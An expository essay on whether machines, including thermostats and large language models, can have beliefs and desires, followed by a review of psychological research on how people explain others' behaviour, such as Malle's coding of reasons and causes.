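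The philosopher John Searle objected in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that any study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. He asked what it would take to show that a thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", had real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, nervous or secure.

Mental terms are slightly useful even for a thermostat. Two thermostats may measure temperature by different means, and the same description of their beliefs fits both. The terms also help when something breaks. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both hypotheses were wrong, because the problem was a stuck valve, but they gave him a starting point.

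Most programs are much harder to understand. McCarthy argued that someone with a program's complete listing, which determines everything it will do, may still be unable to observe its state at a given moment. A simulation may also run a billion times too slowly to be useful. Describing the program by its beliefs and goals may also be close to what its designer had in mind. A programmer can then diagnose a fault as a false belief and read only enough of the listing to find its cause.

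One of his examples was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it does not run a user's job, an engineer might guess that it believes the user has just had a turn or has used up a quota. The engineer can test such guesses while knowing little about the system's internal workings. This is useful because the people who maintain these systems often did not write them.

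McCarthy also imagined robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a simple rule fixes each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbors. Patterns of cells can form computers that copy themselves, and these robots could know the rule and the starting position of their entire world. They still could not predict each other's actions, because a simulation that runs inside the world always lags behind it. No shortcut could work in every case either, because someone could then build a robot that used it to predict its own future and did something else. McCarthy thought, though he had no proof, that a robot competing in this world would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

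A mechanistic explanation therefore makes a mental one unnecessary only if people can actually use it. Both a thermostat's manufacturer and a homeowner who has read the manual can use the mechanistic explanation of a thermostat. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) sets a stricter standard than McCarthy does. List would count something as an agent capable of choice only if treating it as one explains it clearly better than not doing so, which rules out the thermostat and, he thinks, the chess computer. McCarthy would say the thermostat has beliefs, though they are hardly worth mentioning. The two would agree about everything the thermostat does, so much of their disagreement is about how freely to use words like "belief" and "choice".

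### Purposes that come from the maker

A second reason to discount the thermostat's goal may be that the goal is really someone else's. The thermostat keeps the room at 68 degrees because somebody wants it at that temperature.

Searle thought that people confuse three kinds of remark. "I am thirsty" reports a real mental state. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, because the lawn behaves as if it wanted water but has no intentionality, the property of being about something. The French sentence "J'ai soif" does mean that the speaker is thirsty, but its intentionality is derived, because it has that meaning only through the way French speakers use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives pictures and signposts as other examples of derived intentionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle held that all meaning in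 language rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind, which is part of our biology.

Searle used the figure of speech himself. Murphy (2014) quotes him as saying that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature and his carburetor knows when to enrich the mixture. Murphy takes these to be cases of derived intentionality, but they are more like saying that a lawn is thirsty, since nobody uses a carburetor to mean anything. The numbers on the thermostat's dial do have derived intentionality, because people use them to stand for temperatures.

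Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived intentionality with a soft-drink machine built for the American market. When somebody inserts a quarter, the machine's coin detector goes into a state they call Q. Q "means" that a quarter has arrived, so if a slug produces Q, the machine has made a mistake. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as quarters, so vending machines cannot tell the two apart. If the machine is moved to Panama and a company there chooses it to detect quarter-balboas, Q means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Q's meaning changes because people want the machine for a different purpose, even though its insides stay the same.

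Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine. Searle and Fodor deny that anything similar is true of people. They hold that if a woman looks out of the window and thinks she sees a horse, what she thinks is a fact about her that does not depend on how anyone uses or interprets her. Dennett sees no such difference between people and machines. He argues that if you remember what you need to buy instead of writing a list, whatever stores the items in your brain has exactly the same status as ink on paper.

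Dennett supports this with a story about somebody who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and hibernates inside a robot that must protect the sleeper for four hundred years. Nobody will be awake to steer the robot, so it has to find energy, foresee dangers and make alliances with other robots. Some of its plans may even harm the sleeper. Dennett argues that if all the robot's purposes are borrowed because somebody built it to serve his own, then ours are borrowed too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it was not controversial.

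Dennett's conclusion from the biology, that we borrow our purposes from natural selection, is controversial, however. An engineer has purposes before building anything, but natural selection has none, and Dennett agrees that it foresees and represents nothing. It is therefore odd to say that we borrow our purposes from it. Dennett answers that selection can favor a feature for one reason and not another without anybody having the reason in mind. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. But a critic may reply that if purposes can arise this way where nobody had any before, ours are original after all.

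Fred Dretske took a position between Searle's and Dennett's. He argued that when engineers assign a function to a machine's state, that function is theirs, but that a machine could acquire states with functions of their own by learning from its surroundings. It would have no such states when first built. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning, so nothing determines when a state's meaning has become fixed and the state can start to be wrong.

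Even if Searle is right about where a machine's purposes come from, a purpose that comes from someone else can still explain behavior. If an assistant goes out for stamps because her employer wants them, his purpose explains her trip. Searle would answer that she has made the purpose her own and that a thermostat cannot. That may be so, but then his objection is that the thermostat has no purposes, which would hold even if nobody had built the thermostat.

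### A machine that looks up its replies

Learning how something works can also show that it never had the abilities it seemed to have. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers start with every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour, a vast but finite number. They keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it and types the second sentence of one chosen at random. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

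A judge who did not know this would naturally explain the replies by what the machine believes and wants. In Block's view, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, but once we know he is copying, they are no evidence that he is brilliant.

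In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist. It searched what people typed for key words and ranked them. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone wrote that her father was afraid of everybody, the program asked what else came to mind when she thought of her father. It is hard to read these rules and still think that the program was curious about her father. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

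Block thinks that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own even if people designed it, just as ours is our own however much our parents did to produce it. He also thinks that a machine could be intelligent without working as we do. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our movies, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology turned out to be nothing like ours. He claims only that some mechanisms rule out intelligence, and that looking up stored replies is one of them.

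*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes even this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior shows its lack of intelligence, not the nature of its inner processes. Also, nobody could build the machine. If each turn allowed only 1,000 sentences, 50 turns would give 10¹⁵⁰ strings, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This does not weaken Block's argument, which is about how to define intelligence and requires only a conceivable machine. But any real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. To use Block's argument against such a machine, one would have to find out what it does instead.

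### Whether one explanation excludes another

Norman Malcolm argued that a complete mechanistic explanation would exclude a mental one, whatever the mechanism was. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), he imagined a man climbing a ladder to get his hat from the roof. If neuroscientists could trace each of the man's movements to earlier events in his nerves and muscles, using laws that do not mention purposes, those events would be enough to move him up the ladder. Malcolm concluded that the man's wish for his hat would then play no part in his climbing. He did not infer that people have no purposes, because he thought nobody could coherently assert such a theory about everyone, since asserting something is itself done on purpose.

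Jaegwon Kim generalized the argument in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989). His principle is that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Suppose one investigator blames a house fire on a short circuit and another blames an overturned lamp. We would want to know how the two explanations are related. The short circuit and the lamp may each have been only part of the cause, or the short circuit may have startled someone into knocking over the lamp. Or each may have been enough to burn the house down by itself. Such coincidences happen, but it is hard to believe that every human action is one, with a full set of physical causes and a separate full set of mental ones.

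Kim's principle excludes only independent explanations. It allows both explanations of the man on the ladder if his wish for the hat is a state of his brain, as Lewis thought, or depends on one. Dennett had made a different reply to Malcolm in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973). He agreed that discovering a mechanism sometimes makes us give up a mental explanation. A *Sphex* wasp drags a paralyzed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to look around, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the edge and goes in to look again. She may repeat this dozens of times. Her apparent prudence is a fixed routine. Dennett thought that the rigidity of the routine, rather than the mere existence of a mechanism, undermines the mental explanation.

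*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (2026), by Datteri, uses the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that turns toward the kitchen, where its docking station is, after its battery light comes on. Its owner might say that it wants to recharge and knows where the station is. An engineer might say that a stored number fell below a threshold and started a routine that steers the machine to a stored location. These explanations do not compete, because the engineer has described what the "belief" and "desire" consist of in this machine. They would compete only if the owner thought the desire was a cause separate from the program, and the owner doesn't have to think that.

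List gives a reason to keep the mental description even when a complete physical one exists. He calls a state the "difference-making cause" of an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. For example, his intention to vote yes in a committee makes the difference to whether he raises his arm. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to be a cause in this sense, since he would still have raised his arm if a few of them had fired differently. In the same way, the vacuum cleaner would still have gone to the kitchen if its voltages had been slightly different, as long as its battery reading was just as low.

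Some philosophers think a cause must produce its effect, not just make a difference to it. They can argue that voltages produce all of a machine's behavior, leaving nothing for mental states to cause. But they must then say the same about people and their neurons, so this exclusion argument is not specific to machines. In practice, engineers can explain a vacuum cleaner's behavior by its voltages, while neuroscientists cannot yet explain the behavior of a man on a ladder by his neurons.

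### Building a system without writing its rules

For many current AI systems, nobody can give an explanation like the engineer's either. The engineers who make a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language, write a training procedure. They decide how to connect a network of simple computing units, what text to use and how to score the results. The strengths of the connections, called weights, start out random. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely, then repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training rewards the kinds of answers the engineers want, but nobody ever writes a rule for answering questions about Napoleon.

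The engineers have a complete listing in McCarthy's sense. They can print out every weight and calculate what the network will do with any text. But they cannot work out from the listing alone why those weights produce a particular answer. Researchers have to investigate this afterwards, much as they would study an animal, and so far they have explained only part of it. Building a system is therefore not enough to understand it, nor is it necessary, since a repairer can understand a thermostat without having built one.

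This makes the first of the four arguments much weaker, because usually no better explanation of a particular answer is available. Knowing how engineers trained a model does help predict some of its general tendencies, such as producing something plausible when it lacks the facts. Kim's principle still applies, because it concerns which explanations exist and not who knows them.

The argument about purposes becomes harder to assess because engineers choose what to reward, but not what the network will come to aim at as a result. Dretske's requirement that a machine acquire its functions by learning now seems to describe ordinary practice. Fodor objected that no clear moment marks the end of learning, but engineers come close to supplying one, since they commonly stop training and fix the weights before they release a model. Searle could still reply that the engineers chose the scoring, so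 they indirectly assigned whatever functions the network acquires.

Block's argument about the pun changes as well, because no engineer thought of the puns that a language model makes. The closest equivalent to Block's programmers is the millions of people who wrote the training text. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that we should not think of such models as intelligent agents. They compare them to writing, print, markets and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. On this view, someone who asks a language model for advice is consulting its sources in a rearranged form, and asking what it believes is like asking what a library believes. The comparison fits a question about history better than a task in which the system must make and carry out a plan in circumstances that no author described. Block would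 want to know whether the system contains general methods for doing this, which requires looking inside it.

### Whether trained systems have beliefs and desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the language agent, a program that uses a language model to reason and keeps written records of its observations, goals and plans. In 2023, Park and colleagues placed such agents in a simulated village called Smallville. Each agent has a backstory and records its experiences as English sentences in a "memory stream". It uses the language model to decide which memories matter, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for each day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other villagers, asked what they would like to do there, and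 worked their suggestions into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test the agents against the main theories of belief and desire. Many philosophers say that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The party planner seems to meet both conditions. It also fits Dennett's account, because little besides the goal of a party connects all its conversations. Fodor also requires internal states that have contents and cause behavior. The sentences in the memory stream meet this requirement quite literally, since a programmer could delete the one about the party and the plans would change.

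The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something consists partly in being disposed to have certain experiences. He would consider a system that behaved and reasoned like a believer but experienced nothing a borderline case. On another theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be true, so a system that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that if advanced aliens arrived, we could know they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. A skeptic can reply that language agents, unlike the aliens, were trained on human conversation, which already explains why they talk like someone with beliefs.

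Language agents are a difficult case for the idea that knowing a machine's design weakens mental explanations of it. Their programmers deliberately gave them memories, goals and plans, so anyone who reads the program will find folk psychology written into it. But the design also fits what Searle's supporters expect, because the memories, goals and plans are stored as English sentences, whose intentionality is as clearly derived as a shopping list's.

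Language models without such files are harder to judge, because nobody knows in advance where to look for a belief. David Chalmers treats this as a research problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and wants methods for finding out which attitudes a system has toward which propositions. Discovering that a network is processing the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge does not show whether it believes the bridge is closed or wants it to be. His ideal is "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes a system has over time. He uses "attitude" broadly enough that a system might have one without being conscious.

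Existing methods supply only pieces of such a record. Some split a network's activity into features, but these mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that detects a particular piece of information in the network's activity, but the network may never use that information. Many models write out their reasoning in propositions, but what they write may not be what led to their answer.

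McCarthy had already looked for a general rule, B(*s*, *p*), that is true when a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, but he thought it impossible to define one directly for all machines. He proposed judging whole sets of ascribed beliefs instead. A good set is fairly consistent, changes sensibly as information comes in, makes the machine's behavior somewhat rational, and contains no unnecessary beliefs, so a stone has none. He compared this to solving a cryptogram, where one can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never both work unless the message is very short.

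Skeptics doubt that language models have stable beliefs. List reports the objection that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users or to different wordings of a question, so its answers may not reflect stable states of any kind. On this view, the model may be what Emily Bender and colleagues called a "stochastic parrot", which produces words that fit together statistically. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that training a system to predict words could give it beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps predict what people write. They consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question.

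The evidence is mixed. List cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models represent where places are and when events happened, and that these representations hold up when the prompt is reworded. But Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true, and found that they failed on changes as simple as adding "not" to the statement. A model may still have beliefs that the probes miss, but the result shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for a belief.

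List thinks we have good reason to regard many AI systems as agents. For Dennett, being an agent consists in being successfully explained by beliefs and desires, whereas List treats that success as evidence of agency, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real. His conditions for free will are that a system acts on something like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through those states. He thinks a deterministic program can have alternatives because describing it by its goals and options leaves several actions open, even if the exact state of the hardware allows only one.

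List thinks we may attribute free will to a system, as we do to people, if it is so complex that only a mental explanation is feasible. Complexity cannot be enough, because next month's weather is too complex to calculate and is not an agent. The mental explanation also has to work well, and skeptics doubt that it does. Sven Nyholm objects that many AI systems act only when a person prompts them, and that it is better to regard what they do as a collaboration in which people take the initiative. List replies that this makes their agency intermittent, like a hibernating animal's, and that some systems already have, or could have, tasks that keep them active for long periods.

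### Mental states without rationality

The argument from inconsistent answers assumes that something has to be fairly rational to have beliefs. Datteri argues that an observer can attribute beliefs without assuming this. One person may expect the vacuum cleaner to do whatever is most rational given its beliefs and desires, which is Dennett's intentional stance. Another may rely on a rule that if it wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns toward that room. She treats the rule only as a regularity, so it need not describe rational behavior. For example, she could expect a robot to conclude that it is Friday if it believes that every Friday is laundry day and that today is laundry day. That inference is a fallacy, but she can still use it to predict what the robot will believe.

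Datteri suggests calling this a "mentalistic design stance", which uses beliefs and desires but treats them as parts of a mechanism. He thinks it may suit the way laypeople see robots, as designed things that run in a lawlike way but have something like goals inside them, though he leaves this for experiments to decide. Conversely, someone can work out the best way for a thermostat to keep a room at 68 degrees, and expect it to behave that way, without supposing that it wants anything.

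Datteri describes how people think about robots and does not claim that robots have beliefs. If he is right, someone who learns how a machine works can still explain it in mental terms, because an explanation can be both mental and mechanistic. A language model's contradictions would not by themselves settle much about whether it has beliefs either. Davidson and Dennett would insist on some limit, because if the beliefs we assign to a system never relate sensibly to one another or to what it does, we have no grounds for assigning those beliefs in particular. But a woman who searches the same coat pocket three times still believes something about her keys, and nobody has worked out how many such lapses a person or a language model can make before we lose those grounds.

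## What people say when asked why another person acted

Philosophers disagree about how often people explain each other by their minds, and psychologists have tried to measure it. One of the earliest experiments, Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), used a short film of cardboard shapes instead of people. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and then escapes with the weaker man, and the stronger man breaks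 down the walls in a rage.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the movements as human actions and asked them specific questions. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for safety or out of fear. When asked why the triangles fought, half said that they were two men fighting over a woman, and 11 said that the large triangle was a bully. Another 44 women watched the film backward and answered some of the same questions. Even with the events reversed, nearly all of them described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one story, for example, the disc has come to kill the triangle in his prison cell.

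Heider and Simmel's experiment shows how readily people use mental words, but it is less clear what it shows about how people think, because nobody asked the viewers whether they believed the shapes had minds. Heider and Simmel designed the film to look like a story, and they used words such as "chases" themselves because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Malle (2005) suspects in *Folk Theory of Mind* that the viewers mostly recognized what the filmmakers wanted to depict. One woman called the small triangle and the disc "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt", which is hardly a sincere claim that they had feelings.

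### Sorting explanations

When social psychologists asked people why somebody acted, for decades they mostly sorted the answers by whether they cited something about the person or something about the situation. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) shows that this groups together different kinds of explanation. For example, someone may say that a woman yelled at a man because he broke the window, or because it was so hot outside. Both answers cite the situation, but she yelled in response to the broken window, whereas the heat probably just made her more irritable.

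The psychologist Bertram Malle developed a coding scheme that separates such cases. A coder first decides whether the speaker regards the behavior as intentional. If not, whatever explains it is coded as a cause, even if it is a mental state. If Anne was nervous about a test because she wanted to do well, her wish is a cause, since she did not choose to be nervous. If she studied all night because she wanted to do well, the same wish is her reason for studying.

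Explanations of intentional behavior fall into three groups. A reason explanation cites the beliefs or desires in light of which the agent chose to act. A causal history explanation cites what lay behind those reasons, such as the agent's character, upbringing, culture or lack of sleep. An enabling factor explanation says what made it possible for the agent to succeed, such as skill, effort or opportunity. Here is how a coder might classify answers to the question of why the woman at the corner went back to her house:

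| Answer | Code |
|---|---|
| "She wanted her keys." | Reason (desire, with a mental verb) |
| "To get her keys." | Reason (desire, without a mental verb) |
| "She thought they were on the table." | Reason (belief, with a mental verb) |
| "They were on the table." | Reason (belief, without a mental verb) |
| "She's absent-minded." | Causal history (trait) |
| "She hadn't slept." | Causal history (bodily state) |
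| "Her son was home to let her in." | Enabling factor |

"They were on the table" does not mention her mind, but it explains why she went back only if she believed her keys were there, a requirement Malle calls subjectivity. If we add "although she had no idea they were there", the explanation fails. "She's absent-minded, although she doesn't realize it" still works as an explanation, so her absent-mindedness is not her reason. Malle also requires rationality, meaning that the reason must make the action sensible from the agent's point of view. Wanting her keys makes it sensible to go back, but being absent-minded does not.

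The answer about her son is harder to code. It is an enabling factor if it explains how she got in without keys. If the speaker means that she went back because she knew her son could let her in, the answer is a belief reason stated without a mental verb. If the question had been why she forgot her keys, every answer would be a cause, since people do not normally forget things on purpose.

### When people call an act intentional

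The scheme depends on what people count as intentional. Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe proposed five conditions in 1997. The agent must have:

1. a desire for some outcome;
2. a belief that the action will lead to it;
3. an intention to perform the action;
4. the skill to perform it;
5. awareness of fulfilling the intention while acting.

Suppose a beginner at darts aims for the bull's-eye and hits it. She wanted to hit it and meant to, but people may hesitate to say that she hit it intentionally, because she lacks the skill and hit it by luck. Davidson's climber, whose grip loosened at the thought of being rid of the other man, had the desire and the belief but had not formed an intention to let go. Common sense also distinguishes desire from intention. A person can desire almost anything, including that someone else do something, but she can intend only her own actions, and an intention,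 unlike a desire, commits her to acting.

According to Malle, people usually judge intentionality from quick cues, and the five conditions matter mainly when people disagree. The judgment strongly affects how they explain the behavior. In one of his studies, intentionality ratings for 20 behaviors predicted whether people would explain them by reasons or causes, with a correlation of at least 0.90.

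The five conditions do not fit every case. In an experiment by Knobe, the chairman of a company approves a profitable program after learning that it will harm the environment, and says he does not care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the program will instead help the environment, and he cares just as little, most people say he did not help it intentionally. By the first condition, neither effect should count as intentional, because he desired neither.

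Quillien and German, in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, suggest that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it or wanted to avoid it. This can explain the difference, because the chairman might have stopped the harmful program if he had cared more about avoiding the harm, but he would have gone ahead with the helpful one for the money however he felt about the environment. Their definition is simpler than the list of five, but the two agree about most ordinary actions.

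### How often people cite reasons

In a 2005 chapter, Malle calls reasons the default and says they make up about 80 percent of explanations of intentional actions. His 2007 studies with Knobe and Nelson suggest that this figure is about right when people explain their own actions but too high when they explain other people's. The table shows reasons as a share of reasons and causal histories combined, calculated from the averages in their six main studies.

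| What people explained | Own actions | Others' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior they had recently tried to explain | 68% | 38% |
| Set examples, such as telling a lie | 85% | 70% |
| Whatever came up in conversation | 85% | 68% |
| Surprising or puzzling actions | 81% | 48% (strangers), 52% (people they knew well) |
| Actions in a personal conflict | 83% | 70% (strangers explaining the same actions) |
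| Actions in a story from someone's life | 76% | 53% (strangers explaining the same actions) |

These percentages understate how often people mention minds, because a causal history or a cause can also be a mental state. Across intentional and unintentional behavior, 44 percent of explanations cited reasons and another 23 percent cited mental states in some other role. Only 5 percent cited stable personality traits.

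The conversation study is probably the best evidence about everyday life, because the researchers did not ask anyone for an explanation. They recorded 76 students talking in pairs, some with a friend and some with a stranger, about an upsetting or confusing event. Coders identified 597 explanations by looking for words such as "because" and "so that" and for answers to the partner's "why" questions. Even here, about two thirds of the explanations of other people's intentional actions cited reasons.

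The gap between how people explain their own behavior and how they explain other people's appeared in every study. Its average effect size was 0.69, where 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large. An earlier analysis by Malle of 173 studies found almost no sign of a different gap that textbooks had long described, in which people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's by their personalities.

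People who knew the agent well gave no larger a share of reasons than strangers did, so not knowing the agent's reasons does not seem to explain why people give fewer reasons for others' actions than for their own. Malle and colleagues suggest that people who know someone well can cite more reasons but also more causal history, such as what the person has been through, so the share of reasons stays the same.

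Motivation seems to matter more. In the last study, each student listened to a stranger's story and explained what the stranger had done. Students with no special instructions gave about one reason per action (1.04). Those told to make the stranger look good gave 1.81, about as many as people gave for their own actions. They knew no more about the stranger, so they must have worked out or invented reasons they could have given without being told to. The comparison involved only 29 pairs of students, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. If the result holds up, a person who gives few reasons for someone else's action may not have tried to find more, and the same could be true of someone explaining a machine.

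### Which reasons people give

People also tend to cite desires when explaining someone else's action and beliefs when explaining their own. In the first of the six studies, people gave 0.90 beliefs and 0.56 desires per action of their own, but 0.32 beliefs and 0.74 desires per action of someone else's. A person's movements often show her goal, and many goals are common knowledge in a culture, but beliefs are more specific to the person. Anyone who sees a woman hurry back to her house can guess that she wants something there, but it takes more knowledge to guess where she thinks it is.

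In the study of personal conflicts, people close to the agent cited more beliefs than strangers who explained the same actions. This difference did not appear in the study of puzzling actions, where everyone chose which actions to explain and strangers could pick easy ones.

People also tend to leave out mental verbs such as "think" and "believe" when they give their own beliefs as reasons. Somebody who has turned on a sprinkler will say "because the plants were dry". An observer is more likely to say "because she thought the plants were dry", which leaves open whether they were. In the first study, about five in six of the beliefs that people cited for their own actions had no mental verb, compared with three in ten of those they cited for others' actions. A researcher who only counted mental verbs would wrongly conclude that people cite beliefs more often to explain others than to explain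 themselves.

Ying and colleagues found with their treasure game that observers prefer to cite a belief that made a difference to the action. Participants agreed closely about this, and the average rankings from two halves of the group correlated at 0.94.

Their model failed to match people's judgments in one case. A player walks to box 3, although box 2 is nearer, and one of the statements is that he thinks the red key is in box 2 or box 3. The model gave this statement a low score because a rational player who believed it would have tried box 2 first. People ranked it higher. They may have read the "or" differently, or they may not expect a player always to take the best route, which is consistent with Datteri's account.

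### Traits and circumstances

Psychologists have long held that people explain each other mainly by personality, so the 5 percent figure for traits is surprisingly low. In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?* describes a story in which a man gives back some money in front of a crowd. According to the magazine, people who reason about stories like this most often attribute the act to the man's traits, such as his honesty.

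Differences in method may account for much of the disagreement. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, gave 50 psychology students one-line descriptions of 20 behaviors, such as "Matthew carries an old lady's bag to her home", and asked for one explanation of each. Traits, attitudes and skills together made up 22 percent of the explanations of other people's behavior and 10 percent when the students imagined the behavior as their own. The students knew nothing about Matthew except what he had done. If people have no particular person in mind, "he's helpful" is about all they can say, whereas most of Malle's participants explained things that real people had done. Malle's analysis of the older studies also found that observers cited personality more than agents did when the event was hypothetical.

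Böhm and Pfister propose that people sort both behavior and its explanations into seven categories: goals, lasting dispositions, temporary states such as emotions and beliefs, intentional actions, outcomes, uncontrollable events, and features of whatever the person is responding to. They also propose that people follow rules about which categories can cause which. For example, goals cause actions, and temporary states cause goals. In a second experiment, people produced rule-following explanations faster and more often than rule-breaking ones.

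The first experiment supports the rules less clearly. Only 28 of the students' 184 explanations of actions cited goals, while 60 cited temporary states, although Böhm and Pfister write that the students explained actions mainly by goals. These counts fit the model if the states are treated as causes of unstated goals. Still, the students cited goals even less often when explaining anything other than actions, and goals and temporary states together made up nearly half of their explanations of actions.

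People also use causal histories to explain the actions of groups. If many people failed to vote, each may have had a different reason, and it is easier to say that the district is poor than to list them all. Malle adds that people use causal histories to play down how much someone deliberated, which can reduce blame.

### How quickly people infer intentions and traits

The explanations people give after an event do not reveal what they inferred first. In *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?*, Malle and Holbrook (2012) used written descriptions and videos to measure how often and how quickly people made four inferences about the same behavior: whether it was intentional, what the person wanted, what they believed, and what their personality was like. People inferred intentions and desires most readily, then beliefs, and personality last. Asking about an inference may have prompted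 some people to make it, but this would apply to all four. The order also fits people's preference for citing desires over beliefs when they explain others' actions.

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that people first assume that all behavior is intentional, and have to correct themselves when it is not. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, tested this with sentences that could describe either a deliberate act or an accident, such as "He set the house on fire". People who had to answer quickly called more of the actions intentional. In another of the studies, one group judged whether actions were intentional and another whether they were pleasant. The group that judged intentions later remembered more of the unintentional actions. Rosset took this as further evidence of the bias, presumably because overriding a first assumption takes more thought, and people remember better what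 they have thought about.

Hughes and colleagues, in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012), found that time pressure did not make people more likely to call ambiguous actions intentional. People also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones, the opposite of what one would expect if they first assumed an action was intentional and then corrected themselves.

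It remains uncertain whether people assume intention by default. The wording of the sentences may also matter, since "He set the house on fire" makes the man the subject of an active verb, which may suggest that he meant to do it. Malle and Holbrook's result does not depend on this dispute, because people can infer intentions sooner than personality without being biased toward seeing intentions where there are none.

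### What an answer reveals about thinking

People usually explain an action to answer somebody, so what they say depends on what that person wants to know. In one study that Malle describes, people explained difficult actions, such as athletic feats. Enabling factors made up 95 percent of their explanations when the question was "How was this possible?" but only 10 percent when it was "For what reason?" People also avoid telling listeners what is obvious, and they consider blame when choosing their words. A racquetball player who has hit an opponent is likely to say "I didn't see you", which presents the blow as an accident whether or not it was one.

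People explain an unrepresentative sample of the behavior they see. Malle argues that people wonder why something happened only if they have noticed it, do not already understand it and consider it important. Hardly anyone, for example, wonders why a driver stopped at a red light. He and Knobe collected examples of such wondering from people's memories and from twentieth-century novels. When people wondered about others, 74 percent of the cases concerned observable behavior and 67 percent intentional behavior. The high share of reasons in people's explanations therefore shows what they say once behavior has raised a question, but not how often they think about minds the rest of the time. It is compatible with the doubts of Hutto and Andrews about how much people rely on beliefs and desires in everyday life.

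An explanation of why someone acted doesn't show how the speaker arrived at it. A neighbor who says that the woman wanted her keys may have reasoned from a theory of how minds work, imagined being in her place, or heard her mutter about them. Even people explaining their own actions may be reconstructing their reasons instead of remembering them. People cite more reasons for their own actions than for other people's, and Malle and colleagues leave open how much of this is because they recall those reasons and how much is because they want to appear rational.

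### Societies that avoid talking about other minds

Malle, Knobe and Nelson drew all their participants from North America. Other researchers have used the coding scheme in Latvian and Japanese, but these studies still cover a narrow range of societies. In *Ethnopsychologies* (1998), the psychologist Angeline Lillard reviewed anthropologists' reports and argued that Americans of European descent are especially inclined to trace behavior to the individual mind. Elsewhere, people more often cite circumstances, social relations, or spirits and gods.

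In parts of the Pacific, people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind. Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey brought together research on this idea in 2008 and called it the "opacity of other minds". The Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, whom Robbins studied, hold that one cannot know what is in another person's heart, and they think it wrong to guess aloud. Anthropologists disagree about whether such statements express a real doubt about what people can know or a rule about who may speak for whom. People would need a rule against guessing aloud only if they were able and inclined to guess.

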